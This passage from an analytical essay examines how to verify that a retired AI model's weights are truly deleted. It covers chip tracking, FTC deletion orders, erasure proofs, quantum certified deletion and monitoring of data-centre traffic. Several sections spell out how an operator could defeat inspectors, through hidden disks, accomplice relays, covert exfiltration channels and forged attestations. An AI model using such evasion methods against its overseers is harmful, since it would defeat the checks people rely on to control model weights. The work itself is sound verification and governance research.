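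Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks fall outside what these products are meant to prevent. That is a fair answer for their usual customers, who rent machines in a guarded data centre and want protection from the host's software and staff. But O'Gara and colleagues had noted, before the attacks appeared, that current devices are not built to resist an untrusted operator with unsupervised access. The attacks also require administrator rights, which an operator already has on its own servers.

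The equipment adds almost nothing to c, the technical cost in the inequality V > c + qL. Even $500,000 spent on specialists would be a fortieth of V, the $20 million the operator stood to gain. The chance of detection, q, would also be low, because the work would take place inside the operator's own building.

Physical separation would help more than another layer of encryption. The operator could run the model only in data centres that belong to an independent host, and give up any right to enter them. Reversing the retirement would then need the host's cooperation, much as it needs the custodians' under escrow. The custodian could also accept reports only from a fixed list of chips in those data centres, so a key stolen from a machine elsewhere would be useless. But a host that gets most of its revenue from the operator may not be very independent.

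Better enclosures could also make chips harder to tamper with. O'Gara and colleagues describe a mesh that detects drilling or cutting, and enclosures whose tiny manufacturing variations produce the encryption key, so that opening one destroys the key even with the power off. A chip that detects tampering could erase its secrets, burn its fuses, or set off a thin reactive layer that destroys the silicon. Designers have mostly used such protection on small, low-power devices. An AI processor uses hundreds of watts, so its enclosure has to let heat out without letting tools in. False alarms would also be expensive. At an assumed rate of one per thousand chips a year, an operator with 10,000 chips would lose ten a year.

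Al Ramiah and colleagues discuss a more ambitious proposal called flexHEG, which would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof box with a second processor that monitors everything the chip does. FlexHEG could enforce licences and model locks together, but it would need years of research and does not yet exist as a product.

### What Congress and Nvidia are building

Current policy mostly aims to locate chips rather than disable them. The Chip Security Act, a US bill to prevent smuggling to China, would require exporters to make advanced chips traceable. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill and that Representatives Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and others introduced a matching one in the House.

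The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 calls for a mechanism that "enables reliable verification" of whether a chip has been illegally diverted (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The Commerce Department would have up to a year after the bill became law to require such a mechanism, and could choose among methods that include periodic inspections and location signals. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that owners could prepare for inspections unless these were random or came at very short notice.

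Location signals work by timing a reply. A server at a known place sends the chip a random message, which the chip signs and sends back. Data in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be much more than 1,000 kilometres away. The check also depends on the chip's signing key staying secret, since a device with a stolen key could answer from somewhere else.

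In November 2026, MIT Technology Review reported Foster's claim that Nvidia had privately told him it could meet the bill's requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company "never put anything in writing" but that its reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not confirm this. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for location checks, says working prototypes already exist on H100 chips.

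The bill now has a good chance of passing. The Senate had already included it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to add it to the final package. Congress still had to pass the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

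Even if it becomes law, the Act would do little to enforce model retirement. It would show where a chip is but could not disable it, as Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) points out. In the text that Rehman quotes, the requirement also covers only chips that leave the United States or move within or between foreign countries, so an American company could still run an old model on chips that stay in the United States.

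Nvidia has built its own tracking system. Its Fleet Intelligence software collects readings such as power use, temperature and network delay, signs them with a certificate built into each chip, and sends them to Nvidia for checking, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026). The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* described the software as optional for customers. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use the software, and that the software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Signed reports from chips are therefore already in use, but only on about as many processors as a single developer may use to train a frontier model, according to O'Gara and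 colleagues.

Foster wants to go further. Before the Chip Security Act, Reuters reported that he was planning a bill to stop chips from starting up unless they were properly licensed under export controls. Infobae says he now intends to propose next year that advanced processors need a licence to operate and must verify it before connecting. That would be much closer to Petrie's design, but it would still license chips, not models. Processors sold before the law took effect might also escape it unless their owners had to install new firmware.

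## Can anyone prove that no copy of the weights is left?

Time locks, key destruction, escrow and licensed chips all fail if the operator has kept a plaintext copy of the weights. An operator that has erased every copy would therefore like to prove it. It can't do this just by answering an inspector's questions, because an operator that kept a copy could give the same answers. The known ways around this problem each require control over the machine during the test, data stored in quantum states, or monitoring of the weights from the start of training.

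### Why messages can't prove deletion

Suppose an operator and an inspector agree on a test of deletion. The inspector can ask anything, over as many rounds as it likes, and then accepts or rejects. To be of any use, the test must accept an operator that honestly deletes the file. A dishonest operator can then pass as follows:

1. Before the test, it copies the weights to a disk the inspector doesn't know about.
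2. It runs the test on the original machine exactly as an honest operator would, and deletes the file there.
3. Its answers depend only on the original machine and the inspector's questions, so they are the answers an honest operator would have sent.
4. The inspector sees nothing but the answers, and accepts.
5. The operator reloads the model from the hidden disk.

A test that accepts honest operators 99% of the time is just as likely to accept an operator who hides a copy and otherwise behaves honestly. This holds whatever the questions are, so better mathematics or more computing power won't make the test better at detecting the copy.

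*Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) compares an encrypted file to a locked safe. If Alice gives Bob a safe and keeps the key, Bob can give up the contents for good by returning the safe. With an encrypted file, he can return it and still keep an identical copy, which he could open if he ever gets the key.

In *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors*, Poremba (2023) reaches the same conclusion about data on a cloud server. He also points out that an earlier attempt to define the "right to be forgotten" in cryptographic terms assumed that the company holding the data was honest. That assumption doesn't help here, because the operator's honesty is in doubt.

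The argument applies only to an inspector who sees nothing but messages. An inspector who can also cut a machine off from neighbouring machines, time its replies or watch copies being made has more evidence.

### Proving that a file still exists

The opposite claim, that the operator still has the weights, is much easier to prove. A proof of retrievability does this with spot checks. The operator divides the file into blocks and publishes a fingerprint computed from all of them. An inspector later names some blocks at random, and the operator returns them with a few hashes that let the inspector check each one against the fingerprint. If the operator has lost 1% of the blocks, 300 random requests will expose the loss about 95% of the time. More elaborate versions reveal nothing about the file's contents.

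A 2026 proposal would have AI companies regularly publish such proofs for their retired models. Outsiders could then check a promise like Anthropic's to preserve its weights, without anyone making a new copy. One weakness noted in the proposal is that a company could register a file of zeros and keep that instead. To prevent this, either an auditor would have to confirm at the start that the fingerprint belongs to the real model, or the company would have to publish the fingerprint when the model first goes into service.

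These proofs work because only someone with the file can answer. They can't prove deletion, because an operator that has the file can always pretend it doesn't. If the proofs stop arriving, the operator may have erased the weights or just stopped answering.

### Filling a machine with noise

Showing that a machine holds some data proves that it doesn't hold other data only if the machine has no room for both. In a proof of secure erasure, the inspector therefore fills the machine's entire memory with random data, which can't be compressed to make space, and then checks that the data is there.

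Perito and Tsudik introduced the idea in 2010 as a way to clean small devices that might contain malware. In the simplest version, the inspector fills the device with random data, asks for randomly chosen blocks, and accepts if every answer is correct and on time. Suppose a server has 32.6 TB of memory and disk in total, and its owner tries to save a 1 TB model by discarding 1 TB of the random data. About 3% of the blocks are then missing, so 100 random requests would detect the cheating about 96% of the time, and 300 would detect it more than 99.9% of the time.

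The cheat can do better by passing the random data to an accomplice machine, keeping the weights, and fetching each block when the inspector asks for it. Early protocols therefore assumed that the device was isolated during the test, for example by a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals or by nearby jamming transmitters. Trujillo-Rasua (2019) objects in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* that devices can get around jamming and that it may be illegal on some frequencies. He shows that, in a standard model of protocol security, no erasure protocol is secure if the accomplice can be at any distance from the inspector. A secure protocol does exist if the accomplice must stay beyond some minimum distance, however small.

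*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) turned this into three protocols with detailed security proofs. The inspector sets a time limit for each answer that is too short for the device to get help from a distant accomplice. This works even if the device communicates with the accomplice throughout and the accomplice has unlimited memory.

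One of the three protocols sends enough random data to fill the device. Another sends a short seed from which the device calculates the filler itself. This requires far less traffic, but the device could cheat by keeping only the seed and recalculating blocks on request. To prevent this, the protocol makes each block depend on others in a network of calculations designed so that recreating a missing block takes too long. Bursuc and colleagues prove that this erases all but a small part of the memory. They report that the proof for an earlier protocol of this kind covered only one thirty-second of the memory.

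### From one server to a data centre

Filling the 32.6 TB server over a 100-gigabit link takes about 43 minutes:

32.6 × 10¹² bytes × 8 ÷ 10¹¹ bits per second ≈ 2,600 seconds

Copying 1 TB of weights out over the same link takes 80 seconds. The operator can do this at any time before the test, and the test won't detect it. In the model used by Bursuc and colleagues, the distant accomplice could hold a copy of the weights the whole time without making the protocol less secure, because the goal is only to clear the device. That goal is reasonable for malware, since the owner of an infected device doesn't care whether the malware's author has another copy. It is much less useful for retirement, where the main concern is other copies.

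A test of a whole data centre would at least cover many machines at once. Cankaya considers such a test in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as part of a system for checking that rival countries comply with treaties. Cankaya estimates that wiping the working memory of a pod, a group of up to a few hundred AI chips, would take tens of minutes. Wiping solid-state disks would take hours, so 43 minutes is probably optimistic for a server with a lot of disk space.

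The inspector would have to keep all the machines full at the same time. Otherwise, the operator could move the weights from a machine that was about to be wiped to one that had already passed. Filling 1,000 such servers would take 32.6 petabytes of filler. Sending that through one 100-gigabit link would take 30 days, so the servers would need separate links or would need to generate the filler from seeds.

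Timing is also harder inside a data centre, because AI servers can read one another's memory very quickly. Cankaya puts a local memory read at roughly 70 to 200 nanoseconds and a read from another server at 1,000 to 2,000. That difference is large enough to measure in principle, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration over a network. Timing looks hopeless for disks, because the fast solid-state drive cited in the draft takes about 3,000 nanoseconds for a small read, so another server's memory could return the data sooner than the local disk. The inspector would probably have to disconnect the servers from one another, which is the isolation that Bursuc and colleagues were trying to avoid.

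Even if this worked, it would show only that the machines in the test held no copy at the time. The inspector would need an almost perfect inventory, because 1 TB is about 0.003% of the site's capacity and fits on a single unlisted drive. Flash drives also contain spare capacity that ordinary commands can't overwrite, which Cankaya lists as an unsolved problem. The operator would need to keep its current models and customers' data somewhere during the wipe, and the retired model could be hidden among them. The test wouldn't cover other data centres, cloud partners or employees' own disks.

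### Data that nobody can copy

The dishonest operator's first step was to copy the file. Quantum mechanics can prevent that, because nobody can make an exact copy of an unknown quantum state. Certified deletion uses this fact to let someone who holds an encrypted message prove that they have given up any chance of reading it.

The sender writes each bit into a qubit, such as a single photon, using either the computational basis or the Hadamard basis. Measuring the qubit in the same basis gives the right bit. Measuring it in the other basis gives a random bit and destroys the original information. The sender uses the computational basis for the bits that hide the message and the Hadamard basis for check bits, and mixes the two kinds of qubit in a random order.

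Here is a small example with six qubits:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Comp. | Had. | Comp. | Had. | Had. | Comp. |
| Bit the sender wrote | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Result of a Hadamard measurement | 0 (random) | 0 | 0 (random) | 1 | 1 | 1 (random) |

To hide a one-bit message, the sender adds it to the computational bits and sends only whether the total is odd or even. If the message is 1, the total is 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 3, which is odd. A recipient who later learns the bases can measure positions 1, 3 and 6 correctly, add up the bits and recover the message.

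To delete the message instead, the recipient measures all six qubits in the Hadamard basis and sends back the results, 000111, as the deletion certificate. The sender checks only positions 2, 4 and 5, finds the expected 0, 1 and 1, and accepts. The recipient now has only random bits for positions 1, 3 and 6, so learning the bases later doesn't help. The certificate is an ordinary string of bits, so the sender needs no quantum equipment to check it.

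A recipient who measured everything in the computational basis would learn the hidden bits but have to guess the three check bits, and would succeed one time in eight. With 100 check bits, the chance is about one in 10³⁰. A recipient who held back a single qubit would still pass three times in four, but knowing one of the three hidden bits doesn't reveal whether their total is odd or even. Broadbent and Islam use a hash function to make such partial information useless, and an error-correcting code to handle noisy equipment.

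The recipient must not learn the bases before handing over the certificate. Otherwise, they could measure positions 1, 3 and 6 in the computational basis and the rest in the Hadamard basis. This would give them both the message and correct check bits, and they could fill the other places in the certificate at random. The formal security test in *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2026) follows the same order. The adversary receives the encrypted message, produces a certificate, and gets the decryption key only if the certificate passes. The scheme is secure if the adversary still can't tell whether the message was 0 or 1.

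### Why decrypted weights fall outside it

As with key destruction, an operator that has decrypted the weights to run the model can save a copy on an ordinary disk. It can still produce a valid deletion certificate.

Certified deletion can only show that a recipient who never had the key has deleted the encrypted file. In escrow, a custodian could use it to prove to the operator that the file it held was gone. That would help an operator who distrusted the custodian, but a binding retirement has to restrain the operator.

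Homomorphic encryption would avoid the problem by letting a server work on encrypted data without ever seeing the key. Poremba designed a scheme in which a quantum server does this and then produces a certificate, which anyone can check, proving that it has deleted the data. He suggests private machine learning as an application. The original security proof relied on a conjecture, which later researchers proved under a standard assumption, according to *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (Chung, Huang and colleagues, 2026). But the server would have to run the model on a quantum computer, and even on ordinary computers, homomorphic encryption makes a small language model thousands of times slower.

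Size is another obstacle. The strongest guarantee protects the message after deletion even from an adversary with unlimited computing power, but earlier schemes that offered it needed many qubits for each bit of the message. At 128 qubits per bit, a typical order of magnitude, a 1 TB model would take about 10¹⁵ qubits. In October 2026, Chung and colleagues showed how to get close to one qubit per bit for long messages without weakening the guarantee, but the model would still take about 8 trillion qubits. An operator could instead put only the weights' 32-byte encryption key into quantum form and store the encrypted file normally. The encrypted file would then remain after the deletion, so its secrecy would depend on nobody ever breaking the ordinary encryption.

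Experiments so far have been much smaller. *High-Dimensional Quantum Certified Deletion* (Hufnagel, Broadbent and Karimi, 2023) reports what it describes as the first demonstration of certified deletion, with information encoded in the twist of single photons. About 1,000 photons a second got through the equipment. In the simplest version, about 1% of measurements were wrong, well below the 11% the scheme can tolerate, and each message photon carried 0.84 bits of secure message. At that rate, sending 1 TB would take about 300 years, while a 256-bit key would take less than a second.

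Hufnagel and colleagues' equipment couldn't store the photons, so the recipient had to choose between reading and deleting each one as it arrived. They said that a quantum memory able to store and release any state had not yet been fully realised. Archiving a retired model's key this way would require a quantum memory that could hold the photons' states for years.

It would be simpler if the sender needed only an ordinary computer and could prepare the quantum state by exchanging normal messages with the recipient. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* explains why this would probably weaken security. The recipient can keep a copy of the messages, which together determine the quantum state, so an adversary with unlimited computing power could work out the secret from them. The original impossibility argument applies again because part of the protocol is data that anyone can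 copy.

### Returning a time lock unopened

Certified deletion grew partly out of research on time locks. In 2014, Unruh proposed a quantum time lock called revocable timed-release encryption. The recipient can return the message before the lock opens, and the sender can check that all of it has come back. Broadbent and Islam describe it as equivalent to a time-lock puzzle that the recipient can revoke.

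In Unruh's scheme, the recipient has to send back the quantum state itself. Broadbent and Islam suggest that with their method, the recipient could send back an ordinary string instead. The sender would put the decryption key inside a normal time lock and send it with the quantum message. To give up the message, the recipient would measure it in the Hadamard basis and send the results before the lock opened. In their example, a lender holds an encrypted cheque that becomes readable on a set date, and recalls the loan early by proving that they have deleted the cheque. Broadbent and Islam leave the formal analysis of this use to later work.

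Unruh's scheme could turn a temporary lock on a retired model into permanent destruction. Suppose a custodian holds weights sealed until 2032, and in 2029 a regulator decides the model is too dangerous to keep. With an ordinary time lock, the custodian could promise to delete the file but couldn't prove that it had kept no copy to open in 2032. With Unruh's scheme, it could return the file and prove that it had. The custodian would need to keep the quantum state intact until 2029, and the proof would not cover copies the operator made before sealing.

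### Leasing a key

Secure key leasing comes closer to what retirement requires, because a lessee can use a key for a while and then prove that they can no longer use it. The lessor encodes a secret key in a quantum state and gives the state to the lessee. When the lease ends, the lessee destroys the state and returns a certificate as proof.

Kitagawa, Morimae and Yamakawa (2025), in *A Simple Framework for Secure Key Leasing*, build such schemes from the same two bases as certified deletion. In their version for encrypted messages, the leased key has many parts, and each part involves two ordinary decryption keys, k₀ and k₁. Some parts contain just one of them. The others contain a superposition of both:

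(|0, k₀⟩ ± |1, k₁⟩) / √2

The lessor secretly chooses the plus or minus sign. Anyone sending a message encrypts each bit twice, once for each key. The lessee can decrypt with the superposition. Both keys give the same answer, so reading it doesn't disturb the state, and the lessee can use the leased key repeatedly.

To end the lease, the lessee measures everything in the Hadamard basis, which destroys the keys but gives results from which the lessor can work out the signs. A lessee who had already measured a superposition to extract k₀ or k₁ would have destroyed its sign and would have to guess it. With many superpositions, the chance of guessing every sign correctly is tiny.

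For model weights, however, key leasing has the same gap as certified deletion. It stops the lessee from decrypting new messages after the lease ends, but not from keeping what they have already decrypted.

Leasing the model itself as a quantum program would avoid this, but theoretical limits may rule it out. Kitagawa, Nishimaki and Pappu (2025), in *Collusion-Resistant Quantum Secure Key Leasing Beyond Decryption*, note that software leasing is trivially impossible for any function that a user can learn from its outputs, because the user can return the program and keep what they learned. A language model may well be such a function, at least approximately. Leasing is also impossible for some functions that users can't learn this way. Where software leasing is possible, the guarantee often holds only if the former lessee uses only a designated platform, and an operator could use another one.

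Researchers have extended key leasing in several directions:

- Kitagawa and colleagues covered decryption keys, signing keys and pseudorandom functions (keyed functions whose outputs look random) using standard assumptions. Their schemes stay secure even if the lessor's checking key leaks after the lessee has returned the certificate.
- The work with Pappu deals with lessees who hold many keys and combine them. For signing keys, the scheme handles far larger numbers of leased keys than the one for pseudorandom functions.
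- Xu and Takeuchi (2025), in *Computational Certified Deletion Property of Magic Square Game*, let the lessor use only an ordinary computer, but their security proof depends on an unproven conjecture about repeating a test many times in parallel.
- Xu and Takeuchi (2026), in *Error-tolerant secure key leasing for quantum decryption keys in public-key encryption*, made leasing tolerate noise, which they say had kept earlier protocols from being practical.

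Tolerating noise in the certificate can let the lessee cheat. Suppose the sender protects a one-bit message by repeating it for every part of the key, and the lessor forgives one wrong result in the certificate. The lessee can then keep one part of the key, destroy the rest, and still read every message. Xu and Takeuchi avoid this by choosing the error-correcting code and the number of wrong results allowed together.

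These are all mathematical results, not working systems. The 2023 photon experiment tested certified deletion, but it used no memory and did not lease a key that anyone could keep using.

### Watching the weights from the first checkpoint

The remaining approach is to prevent uncontrolled copies from the start. If inspectors know about every copy from the first training checkpoint onwards, they only need to account for those copies and be confident that nobody could have made another unnoticed, instead of proving that no unknown copy exists.

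Cankaya suggests that a treaty could require developers to give an independent body a cryptographic commitment, such as a hash, for every checkpoint and for the training data used between checkpoints. This creates a fixed record of what the developer had at each stage without revealing it. A 90-day training run that saved a checkpoint every hour would produce 2,160 checkpoints, and the later ones would be nearly as good as the finished model.

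Hashes of checkpoints show which files existed but not where copies of them went. For a retirement, the record would also have to include:

- every disk or machine that received a checkpoint or the finished weights, and when;
- every fine-tuned, compressed or merged version, and the model it came from;
- every transfer out of the data centre, including those to cloud partners and backup sites;
- every storage device that arrived, broke down or left, and what happened to it;
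- the erasure or destruction of each copy.

The operator would write most of these entries, so the inspector needs an independent way to catch a missing one. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes devices that hash everything entering or leaving a data centre. Simple optical splitters copy the light in each cable, and the inspector receives only the hashes. Later, the inspector picks some hashes and requires the operator to put the matching data into a secure checking facility, which reports whether the transfer broke the rules.

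In Cankaya's version, the facility can also rerun the work that supposedly produced the data. An operator could disguise weights as ordinary traffic, such as encrypted answers to customers, but the facility would detect this if it reran the customers' requests and got different answers.

A single export may be easy to miss. Copying 1 TB takes 80 seconds at 100 gigabits a second. If the inspector checks a random 1% of one-second slices of traffic, the chance of picking at least one of those 80 is 55%. Checking 5% raises the chance to 98%. To detect the export, the inspector must also recognise the stolen weights in the slices it checks.

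A patient operator could use a slower hidden channel, such as tiny changes in the timing of messages. Cankaya and colleagues add a gateway that removes such signals, along with data hidden in the headers of network messages. Even an imperfect gateway is worthwhile because the weights are so large. At a million bits a second, leaking 1 TB would take three months, while at a thousand bits a second it would take about 250 years.

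Someone could also carry a disk out of the building. Cankaya therefore assumes that the parties regularly inspect the equipment and continuously monitor who enters and leaves and which devices they touch. The draft doesn't rely on tamper-resistant chips to replace these checks, which seems right given how cheaply researchers have broken into trusted execution environments.

No one has yet installed such a system at an AI developer. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a few engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. Training is harder to monitor than ordinary use because checkpoints travel over very fast internal networks. Inspectors would need to tap those networks or treat the whole training cluster as one sealed area. Cankaya says engineers are still testing whether simple splitters work at these speeds.

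The monitoring also complicates retirement. The inspector holds only hashes, so the operator has to archive the original traffic, or be able to reproduce it, in case the inspector asks for it. If weights crossed a monitored cable, the archive contains a copy of them. The operator has to delete the archive to complete the retirement, but after that nobody can check the old hashes. The inspector would have to finish its audit first, then watch the operator destroy the archive along with everything else.

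Honest mistakes would also leave gaps. If an operator made 10,000 recorded copies over a model's life and one entry in a thousand was wrong, ten copies would be unaccounted for. Cankaya raises the same problem for treaties, where the parties can't tell from a failed check whether the cause was cheating or a fault, and suggests that they agree in advance on how to investigate. For a retired model, even a thorough investigation might not establish whether a missing disk was shredded or stolen.

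None of this helps with models that companies have already trained, because a complete record started today wouldn't reveal copies they made earlier.

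## How much is a signed statement of deletion worth?

Nobody can prove that every copy of an already trained model is gone, so a regulator, customer or rival has to rely on weaker evidence. This can be the operator's sworn statement that it deleted the weights, an auditor's report of what it found, or a device attestation, which is a list of what is loaded on the hardware, signed by the hardware itself.

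An executive who signs a sworn statement can question any employee and open any system, but probably didn't erase the model personally and relies on engineers' reports. If a researcher forgot about an old copy on a workstation, the executive can sign in good faith and be wrong. An auditor has less reason to overlook a copy, but sees only the systems, records and people the operator makes available. A device attestation doesn't depend on anyone's memory, but it covers only one machine's protected area at one moment.

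### Orders to delete models

The clearest real examples of deletion statements come from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and privacy law. Since 2019, it has ordered companies that misused personal data to delete the models they built with it. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) describes the main orders.

| Company | What the FTC accused it of | Models it had to delete |
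|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica (2019) | Harvesting Facebook users' data to target advertisements | Any "algorithms or equations" that came even partly from the data |
| Everalbum (2021) | Misleading users of a photo app about face recognition and deletion | Any model developed even partly from the affected data |
| WW International, for its Kurbo app (2022) | Collecting children's data through a weight-loss app | Nearly the same wording as Everalbum |
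| Ring (2023) | Mishandling customers' video recordings | Models developed from reviewing the recordings, "unless such deletion is technically infeasible" |
| Edmodo (2023) | Breaking children's privacy law | Any model developed even partly from the data |
| Rite Aid (2024) | Using face recognition that wrongly flagged customers as criminals | Any model derived even partly from the customers' photos and videos |

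Later orders against Avast, X-Mode, Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics use similar wording. The FTC doesn't always go this far. Its 2023 order over children's recordings on Amazon's Alexa left existing models in place and only barred Amazon from using deleted recordings to build or improve models in future.

These orders identify a model by the data behind it, so a company can't avoid deletion by renaming the model or keeping a slightly altered version. A retirement agreement could do the same. The exception for Ring would be a poor one to copy, because a company knows the most about its own systems and is best placed to argue that deletion is infeasible.

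The companies themselves had to vouch for the deletion. Everalbum, for example, had 90 days to delete its models and send the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that it had done so. The person who signs such a statement risks up to five years in prison for knowingly lying, which may deter them more than a fine would deter the company.

The company also risks a civil penalty for breaking the order, and each day of a continuing breach can count as a separate violation. At the 2025 maximum of $53,088 per violation, hiding a model for a year could cost up to $19.4 million. That is close to the $20 million that reversal was worth in the earlier example, but the company pays only if somebody finds out. Several of the orders came from federal courts, which can also punish a breach as contempt. Cambridge Analytica had little left to lose because it had shut down the year before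 its order.

FTC orders usually let staff demand records and interview employees, but it isn't publicly clear how far staff have used these powers to look for surviving models.

In a 2026 case, the official certificate covered the deletion of data but not of the models trained on it. According to the FTC, the dating site OkCupid gave an outside company, Clarifai, access to nearly three million user photos without telling the users. Clarifai used the photos from 2014 onwards to train face-recognition models. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC on April 7 that it had deleted the data. Clarifai made its statement about the models nine days later, to the office of Lori Trahan, a member of Congress.

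Clarifai told Trahan's office that it had deleted any models trained on the data, but it didn't answer Reuters' questions about how many there were or how long it had used them. It may well have deleted everything, but without a count of the models, outsiders have nothing to check the statement against. The FTC had no power to fine anyone for the violations it alleged, and it did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing.

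### Is deletion a fair penalty?

Supporters of these orders argue that deleting only the data leaves much of the harm in place. A model can reproduce parts of its training data, and researchers have extracted more than 10,000 passages word for word from ChatGPT. A model can also be used to infer private facts, such as health or sexual orientation, about people who were never in the data.

Their other main argument is deterrence. A company that breaks the law to build a model keeps most of the benefit if it keeps the model. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, made this objection in 2019, when the agency fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube but let it keep the prediction algorithm that the data had improved. Deletion also spares the regulator from working out how large a fine would cancel the gain.

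Wilf-Townsend accepts much of this, and thinks the early orders were plausibly reasonable because they concerned specialised tools that relied heavily on the unlawful data. But he objects to what he calls a "no bad bytes" rule, under which any amount of unlawful data means the whole model must be destroyed. GPT-4 was reportedly trained on 13 trillion tokens, and Shakespeare's complete works come to about 1.18 million, or 0.000009% of that. Under the FTC's wording, a single unlawfully used 500-word blog post could be enough to require such a model's destruction.

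He adds that anyone with a small claim could use this threat to extract a large settlement. Supporters often compare deletion to disgorgement, but courts that order disgorgement make a wrongdoer give up only the profit that the wrong produced. He would have judges first estimate roughly how much of a model's value came from the unlawful data. If the share is small, they would consider how culpable the company was, whom deletion would hurt, and whether a narrower remedy would work.

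The size of the penalty also affects how far to trust the signature. A company has little reason to lie about deleting a minor face-recognition tool, but it has a strong reason to keep a copy if it would lose its main product over a small part of the training data. If that product earned billions, $19.4 million a year would not deter the company.

Wilf-Townsend also points out that in a private lawsuit, the company can pay the plaintiff not to enforce a deletion order. He sees this as a safeguard against destroying something valuable for little benefit. For a binding retirement it is a weakness, similar to that of an escrow contract that the two parties can agree to amend. He thinks a public agency would be less willing to sell its right to enforce an order.

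An agency can still change its policy. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quotes FTC commissioner Mark Meador as saying that such remedies "are viewed as the more extreme measures". According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*, the agency has cancelled an order against Rytr, an AI writing service. Under the US government's AI Action Plan, the agency is also to review all its final orders and seek to change or cancel those that "unduly burden AI innovation". Cancelling an order could remove the penalty for using a surviving copy of a model's weights, though it can't restore weights that a company has erased.

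### What a device attestation covers

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, describe a system that runs language models inside trusted hardware, so that several parties can query private data without trusting the server's owner. The protected area hashes the model's weights when it starts, and signs the hash together with a nonce, a fresh random number from the person checking:

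σ = Sign(Hash(weights), nonce)

A further signature ties each answer to the model, the input and the instructions that produced it. A regulator could check the signatures against Intel's and Nvidia's certificates and compare the hash with one on file.

If the hardware is sound, an attestation report is strong evidence that particular weights produced a particular answer, but it is no evidence about weights that nobody loaded there. Suppose an operator replaces model A with model B on 1,000 servers, and each server attests that it is running B. All 1,000 reports can be true while A's file sits on an ordinary disk in one of those servers, or while A runs on another server that nobody asked about. The absence of a report showing A therefore doesn't prove that A is gone, although such a report would prove that it had survived.

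A regulator could require regular reports from every AI processor the operator owns and treat a missing report as a violation. Coverage would have to be almost complete, because the one-terabyte model in the earlier example can run on 13 processors. If an operator owned 10,000 processors and 99.8% of them reported, the other 20 could run the model. Even full coverage would show only that nobody was running A on those processors, not that A's file was gone. An operator with physical access might also forge the reports, since researchers have broken into trusted hardware cheaply.

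Cryptographic proofs about a model have a similar limit. *ZK-APEX* (Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues, 2025) considers a company that has sent a model to users' devices, which have each adapted it to private data. The company later needs to remove the influence of certain training examples, so it tells each device which weights to set to zero, and the device adjusts the remaining weights to preserve accuracy. The device then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows only that the device followed the procedure and does not reveal the weights. Generating the proof took about two hours for an image classifier.

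The proof shows that the device correctly made the new model from the old one, but the device may still have the old one. Maheri and colleagues state that "the physical deletion of prior weights is out of scope". They instead offer "verifiable use", which means that every later answer or update has to refer to the new model. An operator could also prove to customers that each answer came from a permitted model, which would make it hard to bring a retired model back under another name. This would do little to prevent secret internal use, because the staff involved wouldn't ask for a proof.

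### Finding a hidden copy

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists the "asymmetric burden of proof for verifying negative claims" among the basic challenges of checking AI agreements. A single surviving file disproves an operator's deletion statement, but an inspector who has found a thousand empty disks still can't be sure that the next one is empty. Harack and colleagues recommend combining several methods of checking because each has weaknesses.

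The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, already works this way. It compares each country's reports with IAEA inspectors' findings and other information, such as news reports (Krawec 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). Each facility submits an itemised list of its nuclear material, giving the type, amount, form and location, and the IAEA checks whether the totals add up. Krawec's version for AI would list a data centre's hardware. She rates it as hard to introduce soon because no central body has the power to demand such lists.

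For a retirement, the inventory would instead have to record every copy of the weights and whether it was erased. If the records show that staff made 214 copies and erased 211, the auditor knows that three copies are unaccounted for.

But nuclear accounting works because stolen plutonium leaves a shortfall. Copying a file leaves the original where it was, so the totals would still add up if somebody made a 215th copy without recording it. An inventory is therefore a good way to find forgotten copies, but it is unlikely to find any that were deliberately hidden.

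To find a hidden copy, an auditor needs records that the operator kept for other reasons or doesn't control. Storage systems can log who read a large file, and network equipment can log how much data left a building. Cloud partners keep their own logs and send invoices, which list even small charges such as the cost of storing a terabyte, about $23 a month at typical list prices. The operator could edit its own logs, so it should give an outsider a hash of each day's logs while the model is still in service. The auditor could then detect later changes, though not an event that the operator never logged.

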